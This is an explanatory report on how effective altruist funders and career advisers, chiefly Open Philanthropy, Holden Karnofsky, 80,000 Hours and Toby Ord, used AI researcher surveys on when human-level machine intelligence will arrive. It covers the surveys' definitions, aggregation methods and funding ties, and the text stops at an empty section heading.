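# How effective altruist funders and career advisers used AI researcher timeline surveys

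## What the surveys asked and why the date matters to donors and advisers

In AI timeline surveys, AI researchers estimate when machines will be able to do the work that people do. Journalists and academics quote the results, but few readers have had as much at stake in them as those in effective altruism, a movement that took shape around 2010 and tries to use evidence and argument to work out where money or working time does the most good. From about 2015, the movement's funders, career advisers and writers had to plan around a technology that might arrive in ten years or in a hundred, and the surveys gave them an estimate to start from.

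Cause prioritization is effective altruists' term for comparing whole problems before choosing among charities or jobs. A donor with $10 million could buy mosquito nets, campaign against factory farming, fund vaccine research or pay people to study how advanced AI might go wrong. Someone practicing cause prioritization usually compares these options by asking how much is at stake, how many people already work on the problem and how much one more dollar or worker would help, whereas many donors pick a field out of personal attachment.

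The biggest spender in this report is Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, after the period covered here. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Holden Karnofsky, who had earlier co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, led Open Philanthropy for much of the period and also wrote about AI timelines on his blog, Cold Takes.

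The main career adviser is 80,000 Hours, a London nonprofit named after the rough number of working hours in a career. Benjamin Todd and the philosopher William MacAskill founded it in 2011. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) recalls that his March 2025 article "Will we have AGI by 2030?" argued there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with several meanings, by that date. MacAskill later wrote *What We Owe the Future* (2022), on obligations to distant generations. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, estimated the risk of existential catastrophe from AI and other causes in *The Precipice* (2020).

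Most of the survey data comes from AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley where Katja Grace has led the work. The people who used its surveys also helped bring them about. Open Philanthropy and another grantmaker, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, paid for the research reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025), the journal article on the two latest published waves. Its acknowledgments thank MacAskill and Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive. AI Impacts' page for the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* credits the FTX Future Fund, an effective altruist grantmaker, with encouraging that wave, though the fund's parent company went bankrupt before any money arrived. These ties help explain why the questionnaires contain the questions that effective altruists wanted answered, but they have no bearing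 on what the respondents believed, since the respondents were ordinary conference authors.

### Why an arrival date changes the decision

The date when machines will be able to replace human workers affects how much a donor can achieve by funding safety research today, even if the stakes are the same. To a donor who is sure the date is 120 years away, the research looks like a poor use of money, because nobody knows what the machines will be built from, later researchers will know far more, and malaria is killing children this year. If the date is 20 years away, the research looks better by comparison, because people now alive will have to do the work and few of them have started.

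How fast a foundation should spend also depends on when AI arrives. An endowment that earns 5% a year after inflation turns $100 million into about $265 million in 20 years, so waiting makes sense if good opportunities will still exist then, but is a poor choice if the decisive years fall within the next ten. Effective altruists discuss this in terms of leverage, meaning how much good a unit of money or work does now if AI arrives at a given time. A grant that helps establish a research field when it has thirty members may do more good than one ten times the size made after governments and companies have moved in.

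Individuals face the same trade-off when they choose between training and acting now. A 22-year-old might take a six-year doctorate in machine learning or go straight into a policy job. Someone who takes the doctorate would have four years to use it if AI arrives in ten years, but thirty-four if AI arrives in forty, which is enough time for the extra skill to make up for the delay.

A 50% date alone does not settle any of these choices. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the combined answers to the 2016 survey gave a 50% chance of human-level machines within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine. Someone planning for the median could reasonably train for a decade, while someone who thought the stakes enormous could focus on the 10% chance and hurry. Much of the later argument about "what the experts think" depends on which of those two figures a writer used.

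### The four surveys

In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, philosophers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people, and 170 replied. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) divides the recipients into four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek association for AI, and the "TOP100", the hundred most-cited living authors in the field according to a Microsoft database. Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted the conferences. The TOP100 was the group closest to mainstream technical research, but only 29 of its members replied.

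Each person gave the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), assuming that science continued without major disruption. For the 50% probability, the median TOP100 reply was 2050 and the mean was 2072. A few very late answers raised the mean, since respondents could choose any year up to 5000 but none in the past. Seven of the 170 respondents ticked "never" for the 50% probability and 28 did for the 90% probability, and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of the averages. The median across all four groups was 2040, so a writer quoting this survey could choose between medians ten years apart.

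Grace and four colleagues ran a larger survey in 2016, with a stricter definition of HLMI, and AI Impacts repeated it almost unchanged in 2022 and 2023. The respondents had recently published at leading machine learning venues, mainly the conferences NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018) and ICML.

| Survey | Sample | Replies | Wording of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor |
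|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, TOP100, 2013 | 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 (29%) | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2050 (median reply), 2072 (mean reply) | No question |
| 2016 | 1,634 authors from NIPS and ICML 2015 | 352 (21%) | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | About 4,271 authors, from a random half of those at NeurIPS and ICML 2021 | 738 (17%) | As in 2016 | 2060 | 2164 |
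| 2023 | 18,459 authors with working addresses, from six venues in 2022 | 2,778 (15%) | As in 2016 | 2047 | 2116 |

Some documents give the 2022 survey's date as 2059, the figure AI Impacts first published. In the January 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) attribute the later change to small revisions in the code and data cleaning.

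The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then fell by thirteen in little more than a year, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The drop looks like a real change of mind among researchers. The 2023 survey drew on four extra venues, but Grace and colleagues found that the NeurIPS and ICML authors held very similar opinions to the full sample. The organizers also offered a reward for taking part, as the 2016 team had done. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), they offered everyone $50 based on response rates in a pilot that compared a paid group with an unpaid one.

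AI Impacts has conducted at least one later wave. In July 2025, Grace wrote that results from a 2024 survey should be out soon, in reply to a forum question by AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* No HLMI date from that wave appears to have come out since. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review from April 2026, still cites 2047 from the 2023 survey. A newer survey of AI researchers made the news in November 2026, but its headline result concerned policy. More than half of those questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026).

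### What counts as arrival

The surveys define HLMI very differently. Müller and Bostrom used it to mean a machine that can do "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. They coined the term partly to avoid phrases such as "artificial general intelligence", which would have tied the questionnaire to a particular camp, and they later conceded that they should have said what "most" meant. The AI Impacts surveys use a stricter definition, under which HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

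The AI Impacts version is therefore much stricter, and its dates should be later. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* puts the median reply to the most comparable question at 2057, compared with 2035 to 2050 in earlier surveys, even though machine learning had progressed in between. Grace and her colleagues had changed the wording partly because they feared that earlier respondents had pictured a fairly low level of performance.

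Two qualifications make the AI Impacts definition of HLMI less demanding. Respondents were told to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption. Nearly everyone could therefore still have a job for a while after HLMI, in this sense, is achieved.

The surveys' other milestone is full automation of labor, the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the job better and more cheaply than people. In principle, this is hardly different from HLMI. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every job, and Grace and colleagues say that reaching HLMI seems to imply that full automation has already happened or is close. Yet the 2023 respondents put the 50% date for full automation at 2116, 69 years after their date for HLMI. The two questions were presented differently. Before giving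 a date for full automation, people had to forecast when four particular occupations, including surgeon and truck driver, would be automated, and name a job they expected to be among the last to go. Only the HLMI question told them to assume that science would continue undisturbed. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap.

Transformative AI is Open Philanthropy's term for AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of a forecasting tournament on existential risks, notes that HLMI requires AI to outperform humans on all tasks, while AI that complements human workers on some tasks could be transformative. Transformative AI therefore requires less ability than HLMI, but it also requires people to put the machines to use, which HLMI does not. A funder who treats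 the HLMI date as the date for transformative AI will probably expect it too late, unless adoption is very slow.

AGI has no fixed place in this order because its definitions vary. Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of many users, has questions about a weak and a strong version, and the tournament's question about advanced AI falls somewhere between them. A date for AGI therefore means little unless readers know which definition its author had in mind.

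### From three answers to one date

Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys who received the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) answered it in one of two forms. Half said how many years would pass before the chance of HLMI reached 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities form). The others gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years form). Both forms produced three pairs of a year and a probability from each person.

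The analysts then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points. They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that begin at zero and climb toward 100%, with two adjustable numbers: a shape *k* and a scale *θ*. The chance that HLMI has arrived by *t* years from now is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx,

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at exactly 1. For each respondent a computer picks the *k* and *θ* that make the squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities add up to as little as possible. The aggregate forecast is the plain average of everyone's curves, taken year by year:

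G(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N.

The survey median is the year at which G reaches 50%.

Two respondents are enough to show what this does. Anna answers in the fixed-probabilities form: 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50. Ben answers in the fixed-years form: 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40. Both are invented, but their numbers are the median answers to each question in the 2023 survey, as tabulated by Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

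A gamma curve with *k* near 1.6 and *θ* near 15.5 passes within about a percentage point of all three of Anna's answers. Ben's answers are harder to fit. A curve with two parameters cannot in general pass through three points, and the best one for him gives about 13%, 27% and 51%, where he said 10%, 30% and 50%. After 20 years, Anna's curve is at 50% and Ben's is at 27%, for an average of about 39%. After 27 years, the curves are at 65% and 36%, and the average has just passed 50%. If both had answered in 2023, the "survey median" would be 2050.

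The midpoint between Anna's 20 years and Ben's 40 is 30. Averaging their probabilities gives an earlier date because Anna's curve climbs faster than Ben's, so she adds more to the total in the years between. Similarly, a minority who think HLMI may be very near can raise the aggregate probability of HLMI within ten years well above the typical respondent's estimate.

In the real 2023 survey, the computer did this for 1,714 people, and the average curve crossed 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, 24 years after the survey. Individual answers varied widely. By Adamczewski's percentiles, at least 15% of the people who named the year for a 50% chance said ten years or fewer, and at least 15% said fifty or more. The result also depended on the form of the question, with the fixed-probabilities group alone giving 17 years and the fixed-years group 34.

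The aggregate forecast is a different quantity from the TOP100's 2050, which is the median of 29 replies. The AI Impacts data also allows a median to be calculated, using only the fixed-probabilities answers. The median reply was 2057 in the 2016 survey and 20 years, or 2043, in the 2023 survey, both four years earlier than the aggregate. The choice between the two methods therefore matters less than the wording of the milestone, at least for HLMI.

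Adamczewski also tested the other choices. Replacing the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass exactly through all three answers barely changed the aggregate. Pooling the HLMI and full-automation answers with equal weight, on the ground that the two questions are nearly the same, changed it a great deal. With that pooling, and the median of the curves instead of their mean, the 50% date became 2073. Few readers saw a pooled date or the later, full-automation date. Of twenty articles Adamczewski checked that cited the 2023 survey, seven quoted a date for either milestone. Six of them gave only the HLMI date, and the seventh gave both.

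## How Open Philanthropy used researcher surveys, 2015 to 2021

Open Philanthropy began as a joint project of GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, and its early research appeared on GiveWell's website. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), published that August, was the staff's first look at AI as a possible area for grants. It was a "shallow overview", meaning that they stopped work after a fixed time, even if some questions remained unanswered.

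Open Philanthropy used Müller and Bostrom's survey twice. One use was to show that human-level machines were a serious possibility. It wrote that many AI researchers gave a substantial probability to HLMI, in the weaker sense of the term, in 10 to 40 years. That range runs roughly from the survey's 10% dates to its 50% dates. The argument here didn't depend on the exact year, because it only had to show readers who thought of the subject as science fiction that many people in the field did not.

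The staff relied more on the survey later in the overview, where they asked whether anyone could usefully work on the problem yet. They thought the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, so later researchers might do all the important work and make early grants redundant. As a counterargument, they cited the many survey respondents who gave a 10% chance of HLMI within ten years. The staff had not vetted these judgments, thought it would be hard to do so, and were "highly uncertain" how much weight the details deserved. They still concluded that very powerful systems could exist relatively soon.

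Open Philanthropy also had reasons to start early that did not depend on surveys. A research field takes years to mature, and a funder who helps shape one may affect what happens decades later. When it did use survey figures to argue for acting now, it chose the 10% date over the median.

### Muehlhauser's search for a usable survey

Luke Muehlhauser, a research analyst, was responsible for assessing how useful the surveys were. He had previously run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small Berkeley nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. His short review of AI timelines, last updated in July 2016, relied heavily on the surveys and predictions that AI Impacts had collected. He did no new literature search because he had followed the subject since 2011.

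He quickly set aside most of the surveys. Some mostly surveyed people who were not AI scientists. Others surveyed enthusiasts for human-level AI, or people the organizers had chosen without an objective standard, such as everyone at a particular anniversary conference. Only Müller and Bostrom's TOP100 group avoided all these problems, so Open Philanthropy's picture of expert opinion in 2016 was based on the 29 highly cited authors who had replied.

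Muehlhauser concluded little from the surveys except that experts did not agree that HLMI was at least a century away. He was wary of reading more into them, partly because he suspected that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, since a sooner date seems rash when nobody can see how to build it and a later one seems overconfident without a specific obstacle in mind. He judged by eye, from a chart of past predictions that Grace had compiled, that the median forecast had moved about one year later per calendar year, always staying 10 to 50 years away.

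Muehlhauser also considered forecasts made by estimating how much computation a human brain performs and then predicting when computers of that power will be affordable. These agreed closely with the experts' forecasts, but he warned that the two were not fully independent evidence, because the hardware forecasts of Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had been famous for years and may have influenced the experts.

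He answered "Very little" to the question of what anyone knew about HLMI timelines. He thought the evidence weakly suggested that HLMI would come sometime in the 21st century. His 70% interval was roughly 10 to 120 years, or 2026 to 2136, and he called it unstable. He did not say how the other 30% was divided, but elsewhere in the review he confidently predicted that HLMI would not arrive within ten years, so most of that 30% presumably lay after 2136.

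One problem was that forecasters rarely specified what event they were predicting. Muehlhauser suggested a stricter definition than Müller and Bostrom's. The machine would have to match the median worker in 95% of the occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. He also wanted someone to repeat the TOP100 survey every three to five years, with a better response rate and perhaps 300 people surveyed. Alongside it he proposed a Delphi exercise, in which experts give estimates, see one another's reasons and then revise their estimates.

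### Karnofsky's estimate of May 2016

On May 6, 2016, Open Philanthropy gave its first detailed public account of when it thought advanced AI might arrive. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) set out the beliefs behind the organization's plan to make AI risk a major priority that year. Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also produce an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would produce one of at least 1%. He wrote that without this view, AI would probably have remained a focus area, but with a lower priority.

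The post also gives a longer definition of transformative AI, which any of three developments would meet. The first is AI that can do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then remakes the world. The second is AI that can do, at roughly human cost, the tasks behind most full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of the world's wages. The third is a technology centered on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself remakes the world. Karnofsky considered HLMI, for the most part, more demanding than transformative AI.

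He said he began with the surveys because many readers would expect them to be the most useful evidence, although he had ended up putting "much more weight" on what came later in the post. Following Muehlhauser, he used only the TOP100 answers. The median date they gave for a 10% chance of HLMI was 2024 and the mean was 2034, both within 20 years of 2016. He had major reservations about the surveys, mainly that respondents seemed to be answering off the cuff. He considered hardware trends next and found little useful evidence there.

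Karnofsky relied mostly on conversations with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They were early-career machine learning researchers and close friends of his, whom he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. Amodei and Olah later helped to found the AI company Anthropic. Karnofsky acknowledged that the three were not a representative sample and that relying on them carried risks. But unlike the survey respondents, they gave him a long series of detailed discussions that he could join and listen to.

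The main question in the discussions was whether AI would need many specialized insights or only a few general ones. If reading a scientific paper, choosing a question and designing an experiment each need a fundamentally different algorithm, progress will probably be slow. If one method can learn all three, a handful of breakthroughs might be enough. Karnofsky thought that neither neuroscience nor the history of AI settled the question, but that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, had recently strengthened the case for general methods. The same approach had improved performance in image recognition, speech recognition and Go.

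The advisers then tried to list the "core open problems", the kinds of reasoning that people could do but machines could not yet reproduce. Three other early-career researchers joined them for a meeting at Open Philanthropy's offices, and the six continued to refine the list. According to Karnofsky, the list was not clearly very long, many of the problems might share a solution, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Taken together, the participants' own estimates pointed to a 10% or greater chance of transformative AI within 20 years, the figure Karnofsky adopted.

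### Why the surveys were a check on the estimate

Near the end of the post, Karnofsky named findings that could have led him to a much lower probability, such as a longer and more varied list of open problems or lower odds from the advisers. He added, "secondarily", that he would have thought about the issue quite differently if the surveys had put the 10% date much later, or if hardware trends had clearly shown that brain-scale computing was decades away.

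The surveys could therefore have lowered Karnofsky's estimate but not produced it. He wrote that the surveys and trends would not justify his view by themselves, and that they "reinforced" a conclusion that rested mainly on other grounds. Without Müller and Bostrom's survey, he would have reached much the same 10% from the advisers, but with less assurance that he was not badly out of line with the field.

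Karnofsky also used the surveys to answer critics who held that a claim as extreme as transformative AI should face a very high burden of proof. He partly agreed, but replied that the TOP100 answers implied a 90% chance of HLMI well within 200 years (the median date was 2070 and the mean 2168), and that he had met very few people who thought transformative AI highly unlikely over the next few centuries. Given that agreement, the dispute was about timing, and it made little sense to start by assuming that transformative AI was nearly impossible.

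The survey was an easy check to pass. If Muehlhauser was right that people without a clear idea say 10 to 50 years, their 10% dates will usually fall within 20 years whatever the truth is. Karnofsky also never said how late a date had to be to count as "much longer". The TOP100 group's mean 10% date was two years inside his 20-year limit.

A better test had begun three days before the post appeared. On May 3, 2016, researchers started filling in the AI Impacts questionnaire, which defined HLMI much more strictly. Even so, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reported a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years. The respondents who forecast full automation of labor gave it a 10% chance within 20 years, the same period Karnofsky had used. The medians for the two questions were 75 years apart, but someone who looked only at the early tail could have used either one to support the same floor of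 10% by 2036.

Karnofsky had written in the first person singular that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Open Philanthropy later made the same claim as "we" in a note explaining what it meant by transformative AI. It called the view "very contentious" and did not try to defend it in the note.

### The 2021 table

By September 2021 Open Philanthropy had commissioned or written a series of long reports on AI timelines, partly to guide its grants. *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky's post on Cold Takes, summarized them in one table. Karnofsky himself now put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

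Three of the sources in his table contain forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive: the 2016 AI Impacts survey; Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's model based on the cost of computation; and Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative Priors*. Davidson ignored almost everything about how AI works. He asked what someone should expect if they knew only how long people had been trying to build advanced AI, how much effort they had put in, and that they had not yet succeeded.

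The following June, Grilo and Holm (2022), two members of the effective altruism community, wrote *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* for a "red-teaming" contest, in which entrants look for faults in an influential piece of writing. They read the survey's probabilities off the published graph themselves, and their figures appear below beside Karnofsky's.

| Source | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
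|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey, Karnofsky's reading | About 20% | About 50% | About 70% |
| 2016 survey, Grilo and Holm's reading | 25% | 49% | 69% |
| Bio Anchors, Karnofsky's reading | More than 10% | About 50% by 2055 | About 80% |
| *Semi-informative Priors*, Karnofsky's reading | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own estimate | More than 10% | About 50% | About two thirds |

The survey row gives only the HLMI answers. Karnofsky noted in the table that slightly different questions, asked of a minority of respondents, had produced much later estimates. Those estimates were the full-automation answers.

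In the 2036 column, the survey's probability is about twice the minimum that Karnofsky was prepared to assert, which does not fit the idea that Open Philanthropy discounted researchers because their timelines were too long. In 2016, too, the TOP100 group and the AI Impacts respondents both reached a 10% probability before 2036. Karnofsky's "more than 10%" was a minimum rather than a best guess, so it is compatible with 20%. But a reader who had ignored Open Philanthropy's reports and believed the survey would have had at least as much reason to hurry, and even more if HLMI is harder to achieve than transformative AI.

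Keeping the estimate of at least a 10% chance by 2036 made it a slightly bolder claim in 2021 than in 2016, because five of the twenty years had passed. If the yearly chance were constant, a 10% chance over 20 years would imply only about a 7.6% chance over 15.

Karnofsky's other two figures are also close to the survey's, which makes it hard to tell how much the survey influenced them. He attributed his estimate to the technical reports as a group and wrote elsewhere that his best guesses resembled those of Bio Anchors. He did not publish how much weight he gave each source, which was one of Grilo and Holm's main complaints. They asked him to state the weights, in numbers or in words. They also wanted a sharper definition of transformative AI, because his phrase in the post, "a new, qualitatively different future", is hard to check against events.

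Because the weights were not stated, they tried to reconstruct the result. They fitted a smooth curve to each of the three forecasts and combined the curves in four ways. One method gave the most weight to the narrowest curve, with 65% for Bio Anchors, 30% for the survey and 5% for *Semi-informative Priors*. This combination gave a 19% chance of transformative AI by 2036, 39% by 2060 and 74% by 2100. Three of the four combinations gave 18% or 19% by 2036, and the other gave 8%.

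The blend's 39% for 2060 is well below Karnofsky's 50%, but most of the gap comes from the method. Grilo and Holm fitted the curves only to the 2036 and 2100 figures, so the survey's fitted curve gives 41% for 2060, compared with 49% in the survey itself. Applying the same weights to the sources' own 2060 figures gives about 48% or slightly more. Grilo and Holm concluded that Karnofsky's numbers were reasonable, but their exercise cannot show how he reached them. Because a narrow curve means only that a forecast is confident, the survey's 30% weight does not indicate how much to trust it.

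They also asked whether this one survey was typical of others. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), published two weeks before their post, gave a partial answer. It reported on 296 authors from the same two conferences, most of whom had answered in late 2019. The 50% date was 2060, the same year as in Karnofsky's table. An earlier date might have been expected, because the definition was easier to meet. Machines had to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The team also resurveyed people who had taken part in 2016. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the 50% date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change is too uncertain to count as a trend. These results don't suggest that Karnofsky had picked an unusually early survey.

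### Acting without a consensus

Karnofsky expected readers to wonder why, if he was right, so few experts were saying the same. He replied that there was no field of experts on when transformative AI would arrive. Forecasting this draws on computer science, neuroscience, probability, economic history and other subjects, and no job or credential covers them all. He thought the work was more like forecasting an election than doing academic political science.

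He particularly objected to relying on AI researchers alone, which he compared to relying on solar energy or oil companies to forecast carbon emissions and climate change. They "certainly have part of the picture", he wrote, but forecasting when a technology will arrive is a different activity from building it.

The distinction is sound, and Karnofsky used it only to argue against exclusive reliance, which few people would defend. The comparison is less convincing. An oil company has a financial interest in what people believe about the climate, whereas 82% of the 2016 survey's respondents worked in academia, and they answered confidentially. An oil company also has no special knowledge of how the atmosphere responds to carbon, whereas AI researchers work on the remaining problems in AI, and the date of HLMI depends heavily on how hard those problems are. A closer comparison would be asking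 solar engineers when solar power will undercut coal. They might well get it wrong, since investment and policy matter too, but a forecaster would want to hear from them.

Karnofsky's method in 2016 also doesn't fit the comparison well, because the three people he trusted most were AI researchers. They differed from the survey respondents in how long they had spent on the question with him. His real objection in 2021 was that researchers in general did not seem to be thinking very hard about the question. Among the 2016 respondents, a third said they had thought about the timing of HLMI a little or very little, and 39% said a lot or a great deal. These answers don't show whether respondents had broken the problem into parts, as the advisers did.

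Karnofsky then gave three reasons for acting before a consensus formed. The most practical was that there might not be time to wait. If the chance of transformative AI by 2036 is one in five, a funder who waits 15 years for a mature field of forecasters has a one-in-five chance of being too late. This argument assumes a substantial chance that transformative AI will arrive early, which skeptics doubted. The survey was more useful to Karnofsky here than he acknowledged, because it supported that assumption without requiring skeptics to trust Open Philanthropy's own models.

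Another reason was that publishing a claim is the best way to find out what is wrong with it. Karnofsky said that he and his colleagues had first talked to AI researchers and economists, but could not state their case precisely enough for anyone to refute. They wrote the reports to give critics something definite to criticize, then paid outside experts to review most of them. This is a good argument for publishing, but a weaker one for spending money in the meantime. Grilo and Holm's post was the kind of scrutiny he had hoped for, but it analyzed the numbers in only three of the nine pieces he had linked. It also listed the outside reviewers and judged them credible without analyzing their reviews.

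Karnofsky's last reason was that anyone who always waits for a robust consensus is bound to miss important things early on. To avoid that, he accepted "some risk of self-delusion and insularity." A group that had deluded itself could make the same argument, so its strength depends on how hard the group has looked for errors. Karnofsky addressed this by limiting the argument to people who had investigated as far as they reasonably could and found no flaw other than the lack of consensus.

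Grilo and Holm listed the post's three reasons without accepting or disputing them, and did not mention the solar and oil companies. They asked instead whether publishing dates could do harm by encouraging developers to race. They judged that Karnofsky's dates were more likely to calm such fears, because Metaculus forecasters already expected AGI in 2055 on the day he posted.

The red team's critique was relevant to the charge of insularity in one respect. Six of the nine linked pieces were Open Philanthropy's own analyses, which Karnofsky had partly disclosed by reminding readers that he was the organization's co-chief executive. Grilo and Holm thought there were good reasons for relying on the organization's own work, but suggested that he also look at other surveys, Metaculus and research in Chinese.

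### Who paid for the surveys

The survey was the only one of the three forecasts in the 2021 table that came from outside Open Philanthropy, though Open Philanthropy had helped pay for it. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* thanks Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute, and the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, for their support. Open Philanthropy (2016) also records a $32,000 grant to AI Impacts that year, but describes it as general support for work on strategic questions and does not mention a survey.

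The earlier TOP100 survey appears to have had no such ties, as Müller and Bostrom do not mention Open Philanthropy funding in their acknowledgments. Even so, the circle of people involved was small. Toby Ord helped word the questions, and Daniel Dewey, who commented on drafts, later compiled the list of recent AI advances in Karnofsky's 2016 post.

Open Philanthropy also supported the 2019 survey. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a companion paper based on the same questionnaire, lists an Open Philanthropy grant to Oxford University for research on the global politics of AI as one of its funding sources. The other funders were the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund and the Minerva Research Initiative, a US Defense Department program for social science.

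Open Philanthropy's largest grants to AI Impacts came after Karnofsky's table. In June 2022, the year of the next AI Impacts survey, Open Philanthropy (2022) gave the group $364,893, again as general support. Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists the first grant explicitly for a survey, $345,000 in August 2023, two months before the next questionnaire went out. At $50 each, rewards for all 2,778 people who replied that year would have come to about $139,000, equal to about 40% of that grant. Open Philanthropy lists six grants to AI Impacts, totaling about $1.5 million.

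The people who built the alternatives to the surveys also helped with the surveys. Grace and colleagues thank Cotra for help with the 2023 survey, as well as Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote Open Philanthropy's report on the computing power of the brain. Open Philanthropy therefore helped to keep going an outside check on its own estimates. Muehlhauser had asked in 2016 for a new survey every three to five years. Researchers answered surveys in 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2023, and Open Philanthropy supported the people behind all four.

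## How career advisers and strategy writers used the surveys

Karnofsky could question three machine learning researchers until he had an estimate he trusted. But most 80,000 Hours readers knew nobody in the field, and many were hearing for the first time that AI might be dangerous. For them, a survey was the quickest way to learn that people who build AI took the possibility seriously.

Writers used the surveys to show that the question was respectable, to supply a number for an estimate, or to set a lower bound, such as a probability too high to ignore. How accurate a survey has to be depends on the use. A survey whose median is wrong by thirty years can still show that many researchers expect human-level machines this century, but the error carries over into any estimate calculated from that median. A lower bound fails only if the researchers' probabilities are much too high.

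From the start, one motive for surveying AI researchers was to make the subject of superintelligent AI respectable. Some people worried about it while others ignored it or considered it science fiction, so Müller and Bostrom ran their survey to find out what the best experts believed.

### From "many experts" to one in ten

In April 2016, 80,000 Hours released a problem profile on AI, a long article that makes the case for working on the problem and suggests ways to start. In the announcement, *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016), 80,000 Hours wrote that many experts saw a significant chance of machines surpassing human abilities this century, but gave no probability or date.

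The 2017 version, by Robert Wiblin, gave the TOP100 survey's figures of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2050 and a 10% chance by 2024. Wiblin told readers that only 29 of the 100 people surveyed had replied, and warned that many past technology forecasts had been completely wrong. At this point he wanted only to establish that powerful AI within readers' lifetimes was a serious possibility.

Later in the profile he used the surveys as a bound. To the objection that it was too early to work on the problem, he replied that the chance of human-level AI in 10 to 20 years was "perhaps around 10%", so it was worth starting in case that happened. This was a cautious reading, since in 2017 the TOP100's median date for a 10% chance was seven years away and the mean was 17 years away.

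Wiblin's ranking of the problem didn't depend on exact dates. He scored it on scale, neglectedness and solvability, and based the scale score on a 1% to 10% risk of serious catastrophe within 100 years. A 50% date of either 2050 or 2080 falls well inside that century. He told readers who wanted a consensus first that people buy fire insurance without being sure their house will burn down.

80,000 Hours also gave its audience reasons to doubt the surveys. The introduction to *How well can we actually predict the future?*, its podcast interview with Katja Grace, opens with dates from the 2016 survey, such as 2027 for driving trucks and 2053 for surgery, and then reports Grace's own opinion that such guesses are only weak evidence.

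### Ord's one in two

Ord used the 2016 survey twice in *The Precipice*. In his discussion of AI, he quoted its estimates of a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. He cautioned that these dates showed what researchers found plausible, not when AGI would arrive. He inferred only that researchers as a group did not think AGI was a fantasy and thought it more likely than not within a century.

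He relied more heavily on the survey when he explained his best-known figure, a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within the next hundred years. He started from what he took to be the expert community's overall view, that there was about a one in two chance of AI able to outperform people at almost everything arriving in that time. He then considered how likely such systems would be to take control of humanity's future. Together, the one in ten and one in two figures imply about a one in five chance of catastrophe if such systems arrive.

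Ord introduced the survey as a guide to plausibility, but he also took a factor in his estimate from it. His figure of one in two within a century was low by Karnofsky's reading of the same survey, which gave HLMI a 70% chance by 2100. It was closer to the answers about full automation of labor, which reached 50% in 2136. Replacing 50% with 70% and changing nothing else would raise Ord's estimate from one in ten to about one in seven. That change is small compared with his uncertainty about whether people could keep such systems under control, which the timeline answers do not help resolve.

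By the time MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future* in August 2022, writers no longer had to rely on surveys for an estimate of when AGI might arrive. For his discussion of the question, he could draw on Cotra's comparison of computers with brains.

### The 2022 profile and a disputed sentence

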